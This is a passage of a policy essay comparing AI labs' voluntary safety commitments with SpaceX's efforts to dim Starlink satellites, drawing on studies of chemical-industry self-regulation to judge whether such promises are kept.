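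Some of the damage lasts longer. Satellites leave metal particles in the upper atmosphere when they burn up, and DarkSky warns that these could damage the ozone layer. An astronomer who misses an asteroid or an exploding star because of a satellite trail may never get another chance to see it.

AI companies can correct some mistakes much faster than satellite operators can. If a model runs only on a lab's own computers, the lab can switch it off or change its safeguards the same day, while SpaceX has to wait years for an outdated satellite to come down. But a lab that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and switching a model off doesn't undo a break-in it has already carried out.

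SpaceX learned largely by trial and error. Astronomers lost some data each time a fix failed, but there was still time to try another. A lab can learn the same way about a model it controls, provided the first serious failure isn't a disaster. The satellite record is much less reassuring about models with published weights, which the lab no longer controls.

### Rivals, newcomers and growth

SpaceX had a long lead over other operators when it began dimming its satellites, so a small loss of power was unlikely to let them overtake it. The leading AI labs are much closer together. According to Constantin, OpenAI argues for shared rules partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind. At a staff meeting in September, Altman also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that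 agreement may be difficult.

Uncooperative newcomers cause different problems in the two industries. AST's satellites are extremely bright, but they give SpaceX little reason to make its own brighter. A careless AI lab can change what careful labs are willing to do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies that take rivals' behaviour into account. One lab's broken promise can therefore lead others to break theirs, which is an important reason to expect less from AI labs' promises than from SpaceX's.

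Growth can outweigh better safeguards in AI, just as it can outweigh better satellite designs. If a lab halved the share of tasks in which its agents misbehaved but customers gave them ten times as many tasks, there would be five times as many incidents. Unlike a larger fleet of the same satellites, which leaves more of the same trails, a more capable AI model may also be able to do kinds of harm that no earlier model could.

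### Gradual and sudden harm

Damage to astronomy builds up slowly enough for people to respond. In DarkSky's article, the writer spent an hour in an Arizona national park seven years after the first Starlink launch and saw three satellites with the naked eye. More than 100 long exposures captured nine. One visit is weak evidence about conditions at large observatories, but it suggests that much of the night sky was still left to protect.

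Some harm from AI is gradual too, but the labs' most important promises concern events that could be sudden and extreme. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus. For such risks, how the worst company behaves may matter more than how companies behave on average.

Suppose that six companies each have a 95% chance of keeping a promise, and that their decisions are independent. If the promise is about satellite brightness and the companies' fleets are the same size, about 95% of satellites will meet the limit on average, and astronomers will be much better off. If a single breach by any of the six could cause a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the chance that all of them keep the promise:

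0.95^6 = 0.74

There would be a 26% chance of at least one breach. This figure is only an illustration, since most breaches might be harmless and real companies influence one another. But it shows how a compliance rate that would satisfy astronomers could be far too low for AI.

### Do labs have more reason to keep their word?

The best argument for trusting AI labs more than satellite operators is that the labs would suffer from a disaster themselves. A bright satellite harms astronomers and stargazers but not SpaceX's business, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI could kill or ruin the people who built the system, along with their families and customers. Some of these people take this possibility seriously. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills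 and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

A lab that moves ahead keeps most of the profit but shares the danger with everyone. If it slows down alone, it gives up the profit while most of the danger remains, because its rivals continue. Lab leaders may also underestimate the danger, or believe that the world is safer if their own company stays in front. Because they are exposed to the danger themselves, they have a good reason to want an agreement that binds every lab, but a weaker reason to keep an expensive promise that their rivals are ignoring.

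The best argument for trusting AI labs less than satellite operators is that secrecy prevents labs from checking whether their rivals are keeping their promises. A lab may assume that they aren't, and then break its own. Satellite operators don't have this problem with brightness, because companies such as Amazon and SpaceX can measure each other's satellites.

Labs can choose to be less secretive, and two recently did. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models even though they were useful to competitors, and Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. Kaplan's article also suggests placing evaluators inside labs and using independent testers, according to The Rupture Brief. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish and measured it themselves. Their openness weakens the argument from secrecy but doesn't answer it, because a lab worried about a rival's next training run would still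 have to rely on the rival's own account.

### What studies of other industries found

SpaceX's behaviour shows that voluntary restraint is possible, but it is only one case, and people know about it partly because a company that cooperated without a law requiring it was unusual enough to attract attention. To find out how common such restraint is, researchers have to compare many companies, including some that made no promises.

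The chemical industry provides a well-known test of self-regulation. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles for its members. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. They found that members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and do little.

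Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied the same programme using plant-level data from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants had about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-members' plants. Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, combined earlier studies of several programmes and found that participants did no better, on average, than non-participants.

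Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep such promises. They followed American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had committed to policing their own compliance. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

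SpaceX's record on brightness fits these findings quite well. The company started work on the problem before any regulator threatened it over reflected light, astronomers watched its satellites closely, and the FCC still had to decide on more of its applications. AI labs get less scrutiny from regulators. They also signed the White House accord while the government was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the labs signed mainly to avoid regulation, Short and Toffel's results suggest they are less likely to follow through.

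As evidence against relying on voluntary action, Panluek and Iwanoczko say that 78% of public companies disclose their environmental impacts, because regulations force them to, while only 6% of private companies do so voluntarily. But public companies also tend to be larger and answer to more investors, so regulation may explain only part of the difference.

The pollution studies are a limited guide to AI because they cover mostly established industries, where companies knew how to reduce the harm and regulators could measure it. None includes a company whose own staff thought its product might endanger everyone. Still, the studies cover far more companies than the satellite case does. Most found that voluntary programmes achieved little without outside pressure, so SpaceX probably did better than a typical company would have.

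### Four predictions and the AI record

If the satellite case is a good guide to AI, its patterns should also appear in the labs' behaviour. The table lists four of these patterns.

| Prediction | Satellite record | AI record | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep fixes that suit the product and weaken promises that could block it | SpaceX kept mirror film but dropped the visor | Labs added filters and monitoring, but four weakened or dropped pledges to pause | Good |
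| Companies do best on promises that outsiders can easily check | Starlink satellites became fainter but leaked more radio noise | Average scores were 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, and 17% for protecting model weights | Good, on weak evidence |
| Companies that join later do less | AST's and the Chinese operators' satellites are much brighter than Starlink's internet satellites | The first companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, and the second group 45% | Partial |
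| No company offers to limit growth | SpaceX applied for ever larger fleets | OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limits on AI progress | Poor |

Most of the AI evidence was already public, so a match counts for less than a successful forecast would.

OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delayed release of a model are exceptions to the first prediction. Both companies did more to hold back a product than SpaceX ever did, though only briefly.

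The evidence for the second prediction is weak because Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had published, so labs got no credit for security measures they keep secret.

Amazon is an exception to the third prediction among satellite operators, since its first production satellites were much closer to the brightness limit than SpaceX's first ones. In AI, Moonshot removed dangerous training material although it hadn't signed the Seoul commitments. The White House commitments may also have suited the businesses of the first signatories better than those of later ones. When a company arrives seems to matter less than whether its product makes the promise expensive to keep.

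The fourth prediction fails because leaders of two top AI labs have called for limits on their own industry's progress, whereas no major satellite operator asked for a cap on satellites. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief. Fear of the harm, a wish to restrain competitors, or both may explain the difference. But OpenAI hasn't yet said where its first limit would be, and Amodei wants Congress to set rules for every frontier lab.
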